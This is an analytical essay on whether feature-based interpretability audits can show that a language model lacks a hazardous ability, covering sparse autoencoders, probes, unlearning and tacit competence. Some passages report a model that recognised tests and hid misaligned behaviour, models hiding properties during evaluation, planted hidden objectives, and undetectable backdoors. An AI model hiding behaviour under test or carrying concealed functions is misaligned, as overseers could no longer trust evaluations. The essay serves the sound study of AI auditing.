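# Whether a hazardous ability must have a dedicated internal representation that audits can find

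## What a feature-based capability audit claims

A feature-based capability audit examines the inside of an AI model's neural network to find out what the model can do. Evaluators usually test behaviour instead, by giving a language model tasks and scoring its answers. A good score shows that the model has the ability, but a bad score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have performed below its best. Some researchers therefore hope that examining the network could settle questions that testing leaves open, and in particular could show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

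An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help with a hazardous subject might search a catalogue of several million concepts that the network represents, find nothing on the subject, and report that the model lacks the ability. That conclusion follows if every such ability has its own dedicated internal representation and the auditor would have found it, but not if the model can assemble the ability on request from general reasoning and individually harmless facts.

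Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and argue that such rules increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and no catastrophic capability beyond some bound. Behavioural tests cannot supply this evidence, they argue, because a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They want developers to add evidence from inside the network, but concede that the methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. Their classification of claims treats behavioural tests as sufficient to show that a capability is present, and internal evidence as necessary to show that hidden objectives or deception are absent. Oddly, it has no entry for the absence of a capability, which is what the auditor in the example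 reports.

### Activations, features and circuits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer revises the list, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next token. A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and most researchers who look for meaning in activations look for directions in that space. A feature, in this usage, is a direction that represents a property or concept. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are active with strengths x₁ and x₂, they contribute x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ to the activations.

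In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out this picture and its main difficulty. They trained very small networks to compress a list of properties into fewer numbers and then recover the list. When a network had two numbers for five properties and all five were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the properties were rare, it stored more than two, along directions not quite at right angles to each other. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, so the interference does little harm. Most of what a language model learns about is rare in text, so an auditor will probably find that single neurons each respond to several unrelated things and that there is no ready-made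 list of features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering that list. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of entry i, fᵢ(x) is its strength (zero for nearly all entries on any given token), and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total strength of the active entries, which favours accurate reconstructions that use few entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three such dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest had about 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The entries have no names,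 so people, or more often another language model, read the texts on which an entry is most active and write a description. The auditor in the example searches these descriptions.

A probe is simpler than an SAE but, unlike an SAE, needs a target that somebody has named in advance. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without some property, then train a basic classifier to tell them apart. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the network has a dedicated feature for it. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on the aims of the field, describes an image classifier that contains a dog-head detector. One layer before the detector, the network already has features for snout, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog head very well, so a probe at that layer would succeed even though the network has not yet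 combined them into a dog-head detector.

Features act within circuits, which are sets of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. To test whether a feature matters to a result, researchers intervene on it, either by ablating it (setting it to zero) to see which behaviors fail or by clamping it to a high value to see which new ones appear. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

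There is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and wrote with one of them in mind, that a feature is a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. This definition makes dedicated representation part of being a feature, so it excludes anything that even a very large network would work out afresh each time from other things it represents. Even a complete catalogue of features would not list such a thing.

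### Knowledge, ability and disposition

"The model has a feature for X" can suggest that the model knows about X, that it can do X, or that it tends to do X. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between a model knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. One of their experiments shows how much knowledge and disposition can differ. They asked Claude to forget a word. Such a model cannot forget part of its prompt, so the word was still available, but Claude by default replied as though it had forgotten. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict was active. When the researchers clamped that feature to twice its maximum, Claude produced the word and explained that it was unable to forget.

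What a model can do depends on the prompts, tools and further training it is given. The effort to draw out its best performance is called elicitation. An audit's claim that a model cannot do something is therefore definite only if the audit states the conditions under which the claim holds.

The benchmark used in most work on hazardous abilities also distinguishes knowledge from ability. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the version in general use has 3,668. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions deliberately avoid the most sensitive material and cover its precursors, neighbours and components instead. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably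 lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps. The plan to reduce a hazard by removing knowledge of its components also assumes that a model assembles the ability from components. Critics of feature audits share this assumption.

Li and colleagues built WMDP partly as a target for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has specified knowledge or abilities. The common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), comes from the same group; the first version of the paper presented a close relative named CUT. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) gives a plain account of it. RMU needs two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain, and it trains the model to reduce

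L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

averaged over each collection. Here h is the activation at a chosen layer of the model in training, h₀ is the same activation in the original model, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight retention gets. In words, text on the unwanted subject should produce meaningless activations, and all other text should produce the activations it did before. The method is still a standard point of comparison: *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), from November 2026, measures a newer technique against it on WMDP.

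RMU matters to feature audits because it scrambles the activations that an auditor reads. An auditor who runs the model on hazardous text after RMU and finds no hazard-related features has confirmed that the training met its objective, but not that the model lost the hazardous ability. Li and colleagues used this kind of evidence in 2024, when they cited a linear probe's failure to recover the removed knowledge as one sign that their method was robust.

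### The hope of a complete list

The idea that a catalogue of features could support claims of absence goes back at least to Elhage and colleagues. They wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and thought the most promising route was the ability to "enumerate over all features". A test set only samples behaviour, whereas a full list of a network's basic units would support statements that begin with "for all" or "there is no", and might also reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. Superposition was the obstacle to making such a list, so they called any method that produces one a solution to superposition.

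According to a footnote in the same passage, a full list would make it easy to say that a feature does not exist, but that "isn't quite what we want". A model that represents the world well will also represent its unpleasant parts, so one should expect to find a deception feature, and finding one proves little. It would be more useful to show that no deception-related feature takes part in certain circuits. The paper that launched the enumeration proposal therefore did not endorse the auditor's inference. It called for a map of connections, which is harder to produce and would have to hold on all inputs, including kinds absent from the model's training.

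Olah restated the hope more cautiously a year later. He suggested that if researchers could solve both superposition and the problem of scale, a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", and through it some understanding of everything a model might do. He called this vague and highly speculative.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues produced the first large catalogue of features for a commercial model. It included features relevant to a safety audit, such as those for security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power-seeking, and dangerous or criminal content. Many of these also affected the model's behaviour. Clamping the feature for unsafe code made Claude write code with a security flaw, and clamping one for sycophantic praise made it flatter the user absurdly. Yet the researchers warned repeatedly against reading too much into the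 list. They did not think the existence of the features should change anybody's view of how dangerous the model was, since any model trained on a wide range of human writing will have been exposed to lying and flattery. They were more interested in when the features become active, and thought a satisfactory analysis would have to trace the circuits. They also thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and estimated that doing so by the same method would take much more computing power than training the model had.

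Since then the two best-known teams in the field have moved away from the complete account that enumeration requires. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues posted on 1 December 2025, describes near-complete reverse-engineering as still far out of reach. SAEs leave an approximation error that shows no sign of going away. When a researcher switches off one component of a network, other components also compensate for it, which makes every causal test harder to interpret. The team found SAEs good for finding things nobody had expected, but simpler tools did better for concepts the researcher could already name. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the older ambition as reverse-engineering a model fully "so we can say for sure there's no deception there", and called that ambition narrow.

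Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has turned to work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because the need for internal evidence has grown, as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

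Both teams still look inside models. As an example of its value, Google DeepMind cites an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a single direction associated with being tested, which they had derived from one pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. The audit revealed behaviour that was present in the model. Claiming that an ability is absent requires a complete catalogue of features, a goal that neither team puts first any longer.

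### Five steps from "not found" to "not able"

The auditor's reasoning holds if five things are true.

1. Representation: if the model has the ability, some feature or group of features stands for the ability when the model uses it.
2. Specificity: those features belong to this ability and do not also serve harmless tasks.
3. Detection: the auditor's method would pick them out and describe them correctly.
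4. Necessity: the ability does not work without them.
5. Completeness: the search covered every layer, dictionary entry and kind of input where they might have appeared.

Representation, specificity and necessity together mean that the ability has a dedicated representation. These are claims about the model, so better auditing tools cannot make them true. Better tools do help with detection and completeness, which are claims about the audit. An auditor who is 90% sure of each step, given the ones before it, can be only about 59% sure of the whole chain (0.9⁵). If a step fails, the model may still lack the ability, but the auditor needs other evidence to conclude that.

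The catalogue of features from Claude 3 Sonnet gives some support to the audit's claim about representation. One feature is active on the names of computer functions that add numbers. It responds to a function called "bar" when the code defines "bar" as addition, but not when the code defines it as multiplication. It also responds when "bar" only calls another function that adds. Clamping the feature on unrelated code led the model to treat the code as an addition. This suggests that the feature represents an operation, not just a topic. But addition is a very common and simple operation, so this is weak evidence that a long task with many parts would have its own feature.

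A feature's label does not establish that the feature is specific to the labelled ability. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that the usual selection method would label as reasoning features, and inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features became active. Many of them tracked the vocabulary that goes with reasoning. The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect this, which is that training an autoencoder to keep few entries active favours simple, stable cues over the varied activity that makes up the behaviour. A search could therefore find a feature that has the right label but little to do with the ability, or miss an ability that appears without its usual vocabulary.

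To claim that a concept is absent, an audit needs a feature that reliably responds whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this reliability hard to measure rigorously and left it to future work. They did measure the converse, whether the concept is present when the feature responds, and got good results for strong activations. Activation strength is also a poor guide to how much a feature matters. When Claude had to name the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, the features that mattered included those for California and the Los Angeles Lakers, but these ranked only 97th and 70th by activation strength across the prompt. Only three of the ten strongest features were among the ten whose removal made the most difference. Audit tools often sort by strength anyway. In *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods on models with hidden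 behaviours, the SAE tool keeps the 50 strongest features at each token before filtering them further.

Clamping experiments show that forcing a feature on is enough to produce a behaviour, but the audit's claim requires the feature to be necessary, so that the behaviour fails when the feature is off. A model may have a feature that makes it write scam emails and still be able to write them without it, using its features for letters, money and persuasion. Only suppressing the feature tests whether it is necessary, and even those results are hard to interpret in networks where other components compensate for the suppressed feature.

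The evidence against completeness is the clearest. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough on request and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. An auditor who inferred missing knowledge from missing features would have been wrong about the other 40%. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. The team estimated that a dictionary needs roughly a billion working features before it has one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Specialised hazardous knowledge is presumably rare in ordinary text, so the dictionary should cover it least well. These findings also come from only one layer in the middle of the network. The SAE tool in *AuditBench* likewise reads a single layer, on 50 prompts.

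Newer designs try to track what the catalogue misses. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained one dictionary of 65,536 features on several models, then used it to read two new ones. The dictionary left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained in the models it was trained on, and 59% and 73% in the new ones. They then fit a second dictionary to the unexplained remainder. To test it, they used light retraining to plant odd objectives in the new models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand and arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles. The second dictionary ranked the planted mechanism first in all six runs. This is a strong detection result, but the researchers had just inserted each objective as a distinct addition, so a dedicated representation was likely from the start. An ability that developed through ordinary training may not have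 one.

### The rival view

A model can instead have an ability for which it has no dedicated representation. Suppose a fudge recipe calls for heating the syrup to 115 °C, and someone in Denver asks a model how to adapt it. The model combines three facts it has learned: Denver is at about 1,600 metres, water boils roughly one degree lower for every 300 metres, and the right temperature for a syrup shifts with the boiling point. It subtracts five and answers 110 °C. An auditor who searched the network for a high-altitude confectionery feature might find none, only features for Denver, sugar, boiling and subtraction, which are also active on many other questions. The ability comes from how these features work together. Philosophers have a related notion, tacit competence, in which a system follows a rule that is not stated in any part of it. If a hazardous ability worked this way, detection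 and completeness could be perfect and the audit would still go wrong, because representation or specificity would be false.

Templeton and colleagues lend this view some support. They point out that a model without a feature for a concept can still specify that concept by combining related features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Their point is about concepts, and extending it to skills requires a further argument. They also don't use it to explain the boroughs that lack features. They take that gap as a sign that the model has many more features than they found and that a larger dictionary might recover them.

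Defenders of the audit also have a good reply to the fudge case. While the model works out the answer, its activations must carry intermediate results, and the Kobe Bryant example shows that an SAE can sometimes detect them. A hazardous task may also depend on rare facts, which would have features of their own that an auditor could look for. Proponents of the rival view don't dispute either point. They hold that these intermediate results appear only when somebody sets the task, so a search on other prompts will miss them, and that even when they do appear, they may look like ordinary chemistry or ordinary code. The audit is therefore much better suited to an ability that depends on a single obscure fact than to one that combines many common facts.

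A search that finds no feature is consistent with both views. The boroughs without features may have features too rare for the dictionary to include, or the model may represent those boroughs by combining other features. Interventions can distinguish the two views. If an ability has a dedicated representation, switching that representation off should remove the ability and leave related abilities mostly intact, and a model never trained on the relevant material should fail at the task however well it reasons. If the model assembles the ability from shared parts, suppression should either fail or damage harmless skills along with the harmful one, and the model should recover a deleted fact whenever the remaining facts imply it.

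## Theoretical arguments about explicit and distributed competence

Philosophers argued long before language models existed about whether a person or machine that can do something must contain a part that represents that ability. Interpretability researchers returned to the question once SAEs began to produce large catalogues of features. Their arguments are about what to expect of networks in general, so they can support or weaken a step in the auditor's reasoning but can't show whether a particular model has a particular ability.

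### The strong feature hypothesis

The most direct attack on the plan to enumerate features is Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, partly on SAEs, but wrote in a personal capacity. The essay begins with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store the variables they compute with as directions in activation space. Smith separates two versions of it:

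- Weak: networks store some or many of these variables as directions.
- Strong: networks store all of them, or the vast majority, as directions.

Smith considers the weak version well supported, since researchers often find uncontroversial examples. More examples add little support for the strong version, because SAEs and probes are designed to find directions and would rarely detect a variable stored in some other form.

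Much SAE research also assumes that each direction has a single meaning, which a person could state without studying the rest of the network. Smith treats this as a separate assumption, because a network could store everything as directions and still have many that make no sense in isolation. Suppose a network repeats an internal procedure several times and keeps count along one direction. That direction would have a precise function but correspond to nothing in the text the model reads or writes, so an auditor would learn very little from the texts that activate it most. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points to "ID" vectors as another possible case, since they may store information by reference, identifying something without describing it.

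A direction's meaning may also depend on where the network uses it. Smith studied how small open models in the Pythia family handle relative clauses, and found several features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The texts that most strongly activated these features suggested something more specific, so an auditor who labelled the features from those texts would have missed their role in the circuit.

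If the strong hypothesis and the single-meaning assumption were both true, a large enough catalogue would describe a model completely. Smith argues that researchers need both assumptions to guarantee that a model represents nothing worrying, but only the weak hypothesis to find one clear example of a model that does. Smith doubts both of the stronger assumptions. Of the five steps in the auditor's reasoning, the strong hypothesis would help with representation and the single-meaning assumption with detection.

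But even together they would not be enough. In the fudge example, every variable in the calculation could have its own direction, as the strong hypothesis requires, and the network could still have no direction for high-altitude confectionery. The hypothesis covers only the variables that a network uses. A network need not use a variable for the task as a whole, so the auditor has to assume that it does.

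Smith has since become more confident, writing in a later review of the essay that "is wrong" would have been a better title and that the view it attacked had become much less common. Smith also noted in a comment that stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict that wide enough SAEs should converge on a set of true features, and that researchers had seen no sign of this even in toy models. This counts against the completeness step, because an auditor can't list every feature if there is no fixed set of features to list.

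Smith also cites *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) as evidence that some features are not one-dimensional. The paper describes models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. This is a smaller problem for the auditor because a circle used only for weekdays is still a dedicated representation, although a tool that lists directions one at a time may split it into pieces and mislabel them. One reader of Smith's essay raised a harder problem: existing methods can't distinguish a network whose variables are not directions from one whose directions mean nothing to people. The auditor's search would find nothing in either case, whether because the ability isn't represented as a direction or because the auditor can't recognize the direction that represents it.

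### Tacit competence in calculators and chess programs

Smith takes the argument about tacit competence from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1982 essay "Styles of Mental Representation". Dennett objected to a common view in cognitive science, that a system can use information only if some symbol inside it encodes that information. According to Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000), Dennett called information explicit if a physical object in the relevant part of the system encodes it and the system has a mechanism for reading it. He called information implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit. Dennett had already given an example of a belief that nobody needs to store in *Brainstorms* (1978): people have believed for years that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though the thought had probably never occurred to them.

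Information is tacit when a system works in accordance with it but holds it neither explicitly nor implicitly. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains the idea with Dennett's example of a pocket calculator. The calculator adds 2 and 2 without looking up a rule, because its engineers arranged the circuits so that the answer comes out as 4. A calculator that worked from a stored table of sums would give the same answers, and each entry in its table would be an explicit representation. An inspector who searched the ordinary calculator for such entries would find none and might wrongly conclude that it couldn't add.

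Dennett's best-known example comes from a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many levels of explicit representation, but nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Chandler reports the philosopher Robert Cummins's explanation of how such a habit could arise. A program might favor both bringing out its less valuable pieces first and making aggressive moves. Early in the game the less valuable pieces have few aggressive moves available, so the more valuable ones tend to come out instead.

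A complete list of that program's variables would not include the queen habit, so the example counts directly against the representation step. But the habit is a tendency, while the auditor is asking about an ability. The program's parts were also readable, so anyone who found the two preferences and worked out how they interact could have predicted what the queen would do. The example therefore shows that an inspector has to understand how the parts work together, but not that inspection is hopeless.

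According to Chandler, the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose theory Dennett was attacking, accepted that people ascribe beliefs to systems that contain no matching representation, but replied that such beliefs can't explain behaviour. This may be a good objection to Dennett's account of belief, but it is little help to an auditor, who needs to know what a model can do whether or not the best explanation mentions a representation.

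Dennett also imagined two robots with equivalent programs that differ in notation and in how they compute. He thought both would have the same beliefs, since the same predictions would be true of both. Two models could likewise have the same ability but produce it by different means. If so, an auditor who has learned which features one model uses can't rule out the ability in another model just because that model lacks those features.

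It is hard to say how far this reasoning extends to language models. Dennett admitted that he had given only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition" of "tacit", and Chandler criticises him for it. Dennett's examples show that some competences are tacit, but they don't provide a test for telling which of a model's abilities are tacit and which are explicit.

Smith also argues that explaining competence by representations leads to a regress. Suppose we explain a player's choice of a legal chess move by saying that the player has a mental picture of the board. The player must still choose a move on the pictured board, which is almost the same problem. A stored rule for how knights move doesn't solve it either, because something has to apply the rule. At some point the explanation must end in machinery that does the right thing without using a representation. In the later review, Smith thought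 this objection was probably always fatal to versions of the strong hypothesis that give every feature a single meaning.

The regress refutes the claim that everything a network can do depends on an explicit representation of how to do it. It is a weaker objection to auditing, because it ends in small operations, such as applying one rule to one piece. A hazardous ability would be built from many such operations, and it could have a feature of its own even if they did not. The queen habit is a better model of the auditor's problem, because the habit is not explicitly represented even though its parts are.

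### Reasons that lie in a search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program with real ability at chess, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a tree search that explores possible continuations of the game. Smith considers why AlphaZero correctly prefers one move to another. Sometimes a researcher could read the reason from the network, since it represents some facts about the strength of a position. But if the program chose the move because it searched 200 moves deep and the positions that followed were better on average, the reason is the whole search, and there may be no variable that contains it.

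An audit of AlphaZero's network alone would miss much of the system's strength at chess, however good the audit's tools were. The example bears on the completeness step as well as on representation, because the result depends on whether the auditor examines the network or the whole system that uses it. Auditors face the same choice with a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning or runs inside a program that calls it many times.

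Defenders of feature audits can point out that AlphaZero's search stores an estimated value for each move it considers, and Smith concedes that some variable must register the choice of one move over another. Smith replies that this variable represents the decision, which anybody could learn by watching the move, and not the reasons for it. Smith would also be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and offers AlphaZero only as proof that tacit computation can produce great skill. The example does not show how often language models work this way.

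### The case for readable features

The case that audits can find a dedicated representation starts with how networks are built. Elhage and colleagues point out that most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, which multiply activations by weights and add up the results. A neuron in the next layer can read a variable in a single step if the network stores it as a direction in its activations, whereas recovering it from a more complicated form may take several layers. Directions also help the network generalise, because whatever it learns to do with a variable in one context carries over to others. Elhage and colleagues accept that non-linear representations are possible but expect them to be inefficient.

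Training should therefore favour variables that the network computes once and uses in many places. This is a good reason to expect readable features, and it supports the representation step for common concepts. But it also undermines specificity, which makes audits harder. A variable gets a training signal from every task that uses it, so one that serves only a single rare task gets very little. The pressure that makes features readable therefore also favours building rare abilities from shared variables.

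According to a comment on Smith's essay, a specific direction is more likely when a network has to make a decision, such as whether an input belongs to some category. A boundary then separates the inputs that get one response from those that get the other, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary represents the decision. Smith replied that the direction controlling whether a model refuses a request is one of the more robust findings in the field. Since developers train models to refuse hazardous requests, it is reasonable to expect features that recognise such requests. But a model could have such a feature without being able to fulfil the requests, and a model that nobody had trained to refuse could have the ability without the feature.

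The best argument for the auditor concerns long tasks. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work on each token and must spread a long task over many tokens. Whatever a later step needs from an earlier one must be kept in a usable form, either in the text written so far or in the activations that the network stores for earlier tokens. If a model is planning a train journey from Lisbon to Warsaw, for example, the arrival time in Paris determines which connections are possible. An auditor who watched the model plan the journey could therefore hope to read the arrival time from the text or the activations.

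Dennett's own examples support the view that a tacit rule can operate on explicit contents, so a critic who relies on him has to accept it. Spitzer quotes him as saying that a calculator works without explicit representations except for the questions, the answers and "a variety of interim results". Dennett also believed that what a system can do limits its structure, and wrote, "If our brains were as homogeneous as jelly we could not think."

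When two situations in a long task call for different continuations, a model can respond differently to them only if the text and activations it carries forward differ between the two. That difference need not lie along a single direction. For example, the states of ten lamps, each on or off, determine whether the number lit is odd, but no weighted sum of the ten on-off values can separate odd from even. A linear probe trained on those values would fail, but a network with another layer could work out the answer.

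Even when the traces are easy to read, they support a weaker conclusion than the auditor wants. They make it likely that a model represents the intermediate results of a long task and needs them to complete it. But those results are usually not specific to the hazardous task. Arrival times, for example, also matter for theatre visits and dentist appointments. To detect the ability, the auditor still has to observe the model attempting the task, or something very like it.

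Defenders could answer that a pattern can be distinctive even when its parts are not. Train times, border crossings and hotel prices each come up in many conversations, but a long sequence containing all three probably means someone is planning a trip. A classifier trained on sequences of features might likewise recognise a hazardous task even when each feature is harmless on its own. This seems right, and it is a good reason to monitor a model while it works. But somebody has to know the pattern in advance, and a model may be able to reach the same result by a route nobody anticipated.

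### Composition and superposition

The dispute so far is about whether a combination of features needs a feature of its own. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, offers a clearer way to frame this question. People often call a network's representations distributed, meaning that the network doesn't represent each item with a single neuron. Olah argues that the word covers two different strategies, composition and superposition, and explains them with coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe.

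Three colours and three shapes make nine possible coloured shapes. A network could use a local code, with nine neurons, one for each combination. It could instead use composition, with six neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a red triangle by activating "red" and "triangle" together. Or it could carry superposition to its limit and give each combination its own pattern across four on-off neurons, which have 16 possible patterns. This last code uses the fewest neurons, but it represents a red triangle and a red circle as unrelated items, so nothing in it stands for red.

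The strategies use the same limited set of activation patterns, so relying more on one leaves fewer patterns for the other. Ten neurons that are either on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. They can represent ten independent properties in every combination, or 1,024 separate items that never occur together, but not 1,024 properties that combine freely. A network can mix the strategies if only a few properties are present at a time, as in language, because most combinations then never occur and their patterns can represent other features.

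How a model represents a hazardous combination determines what an audit's catalogue would contain. If the model uses a local code or pure superposition, the combination has its own feature, and a good enough tool could list it. If the model represents the combination by composition, even a perfect list contains only the parts. An auditor could therefore correctly list "red" and "triangle" but no "red triangle", even though the model can represent red triangles. A probe could still pick them out, as in the dog-head example, because for a single shape the sum of "red" and "triangle" reaches two only when both are active.

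Olah also notes that a local code can make some distinctions in one linear step that a compositional code can't. Suppose a later neuron should respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to white circles or black triangles. A weighted sum is enough if each combination has its own neuron. With separate colour and shape neurons, no weighted sum works, because black should raise the response for one shape and lower it for the other. This suggests that a network is more likely to compute features for combinations when its task often requires such distinctions than when it can treat each combination as the sum of its parts. The auditor's assumption is therefore more plausible for abilities in which a combination requires a response that is not the sum of the responses to its parts.

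A network must also represent which features belong together. If a picture contains a red circle and a blue square, activating "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" does not record which colour belongs to which shape. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* discusses ID vectors as one possible solution, but an auditor would struggle to label such directions.

SAEs may also learn entries for combinations that the network does not treat as units. Smith imagines a model that uses six features for three colours and three shapes, and warns that an SAE with too many entries might learn the nine combinations instead. The usual penalty on total activation strength encourages this. If the directions for red and triangle are perpendicular and of length one, an SAE that reconstructs a red triangle from those two entries uses each at strength 1, for a total of 2. An SAE with a single red-triangle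 entry, also of length one, needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single entry incurs a smaller penalty, so an SAE with room for all nine combinations will tend to learn them.

A larger dictionary may contain more entries without being closer to the model's own variables. Smith notes that, in the limit, a sparse autoencoder could learn one entry for each piece of data. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* argues that there is no single correct count of the features in a layer of a simple network, even though two variables, redness and cubeness, describe the network's behaviour well. Even an entry that appears dedicated to a hazardous ability may be a product of the dictionary and not of the model.

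### Counting combinations

Composition lets a modest number of skills cover an enormous number of tasks. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model has 1,000 separate skills and that each task requires five of them. The number of possible sets is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries, or one for every 243,000 sets of five skills. The model itself is unlikely to have learned a feature for each set, so a better SAE would not solve this. Superposition would leave room for a vast number of features, but a network needs examples to learn how to use each one. Meta reported training its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is fewer than two per set. A single example of a task that uses five skills would take many more.

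The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each task required only two skills, there would be 499,500 pairs, and the dictionary could hold them all. With three skills, there would be about 166 million sets, roughly five times the size of the dictionary. Most sets of five may also not form a task that anybody would want to do. If only one in a million did, about 8.25 million would remain, and these would fit. The calculation also assumes that a model can combine its skills in ways it has never seen, which needs separate evidence.

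Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal gave a theoretical argument for this in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They assumed that each piece of text draws on a random handful of skills, and that a model's prediction errors show which pieces it has failed to understand. As a model grows, its avoidable errors become rarer at a known rate. Because the skills are mixed at random, the remaining errors can't all be concentrated in a large group of skill combinations. From this, Arora and Goyal predicted that a larger model with k times less avoidable error will handle sets of k skills as well as the smaller model handled single skills. The theory deliberately leaves out what happens inside the network. It also depends on the assumption of random mixing, but real writing tends to use the same skills together.

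The same group tested the idea in *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). They listed about 100 language skills, such as using a metaphor or showing a self-serving bias, and about 100 everyday topics, such as gardening. They then asked models to write a few sentences on a randomly chosen topic, using every skill in a randomly chosen set. With 100 skills there are about 75 million sets of five, which makes 7.5 billion possible requests across 100 topics. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did reasonably well with five skills. The group calculated that its training text was unlikely to have contained many of the combinations it produced.

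In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues trained smaller models on texts that combined up to three skills. The models improved at combining four and five skills, and at combining skills absent from the training examples. They seem to have learned a general ability to combine skills, which they could apply to skills they already had.

These experiments are good evidence against the representation step as a general rule. A model can produce a combination that it never met in training, even though it can't have learned a feature specifically for that combination. But a short text about gardening is an easy case, because a metaphor in one sentence and a self-serving bias in the next have little need to depend on each other. In a long technical task, a mistake in the third step can ruin the tenth. Success at *Skill-Mix* therefore doesn't establish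 that a model can assemble every long procedure whose parts it knows. The dependence between steps also makes readable traces more likely.

Counting combinations is also weak evidence about any particular hazard. An auditor is concerned with a few dangerous combinations, not a typical set drawn from 8.25 trillion, and the combinations people write about recur constantly. Baking bread requires some knowledge of yeast, heat, timing and texture, and training text contains so much about baking that a model probably has features for many parts of the process and for the process as a whole. A model could form features for a hazardous procedure in the same way if the procedure appears often enough in its training text. The auditor's assumption is more plausible for well-documented procedures than for new ones that a model would have to put together itself.

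Theory favours the critics much more strongly in one setting, where the builder of a network deliberately hides a function in it. Cryptographers have proved, under assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, that the builder can do this so that no efficient inspection will detect the function. The proofs depend on this deliberate disguise. Nobody arranges one when a model picks up an ability from ordinary training, so that ability may be quite easy to find.

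## Circuit studies of how models combine what they know

Researchers can trace a model's computation as it happens to investigate whether the model has a feature for a combination or only for its parts. They usually choose small, harmless tasks with obvious steps, such as naming a state capital or adding two numbers, so that they know what to look for.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

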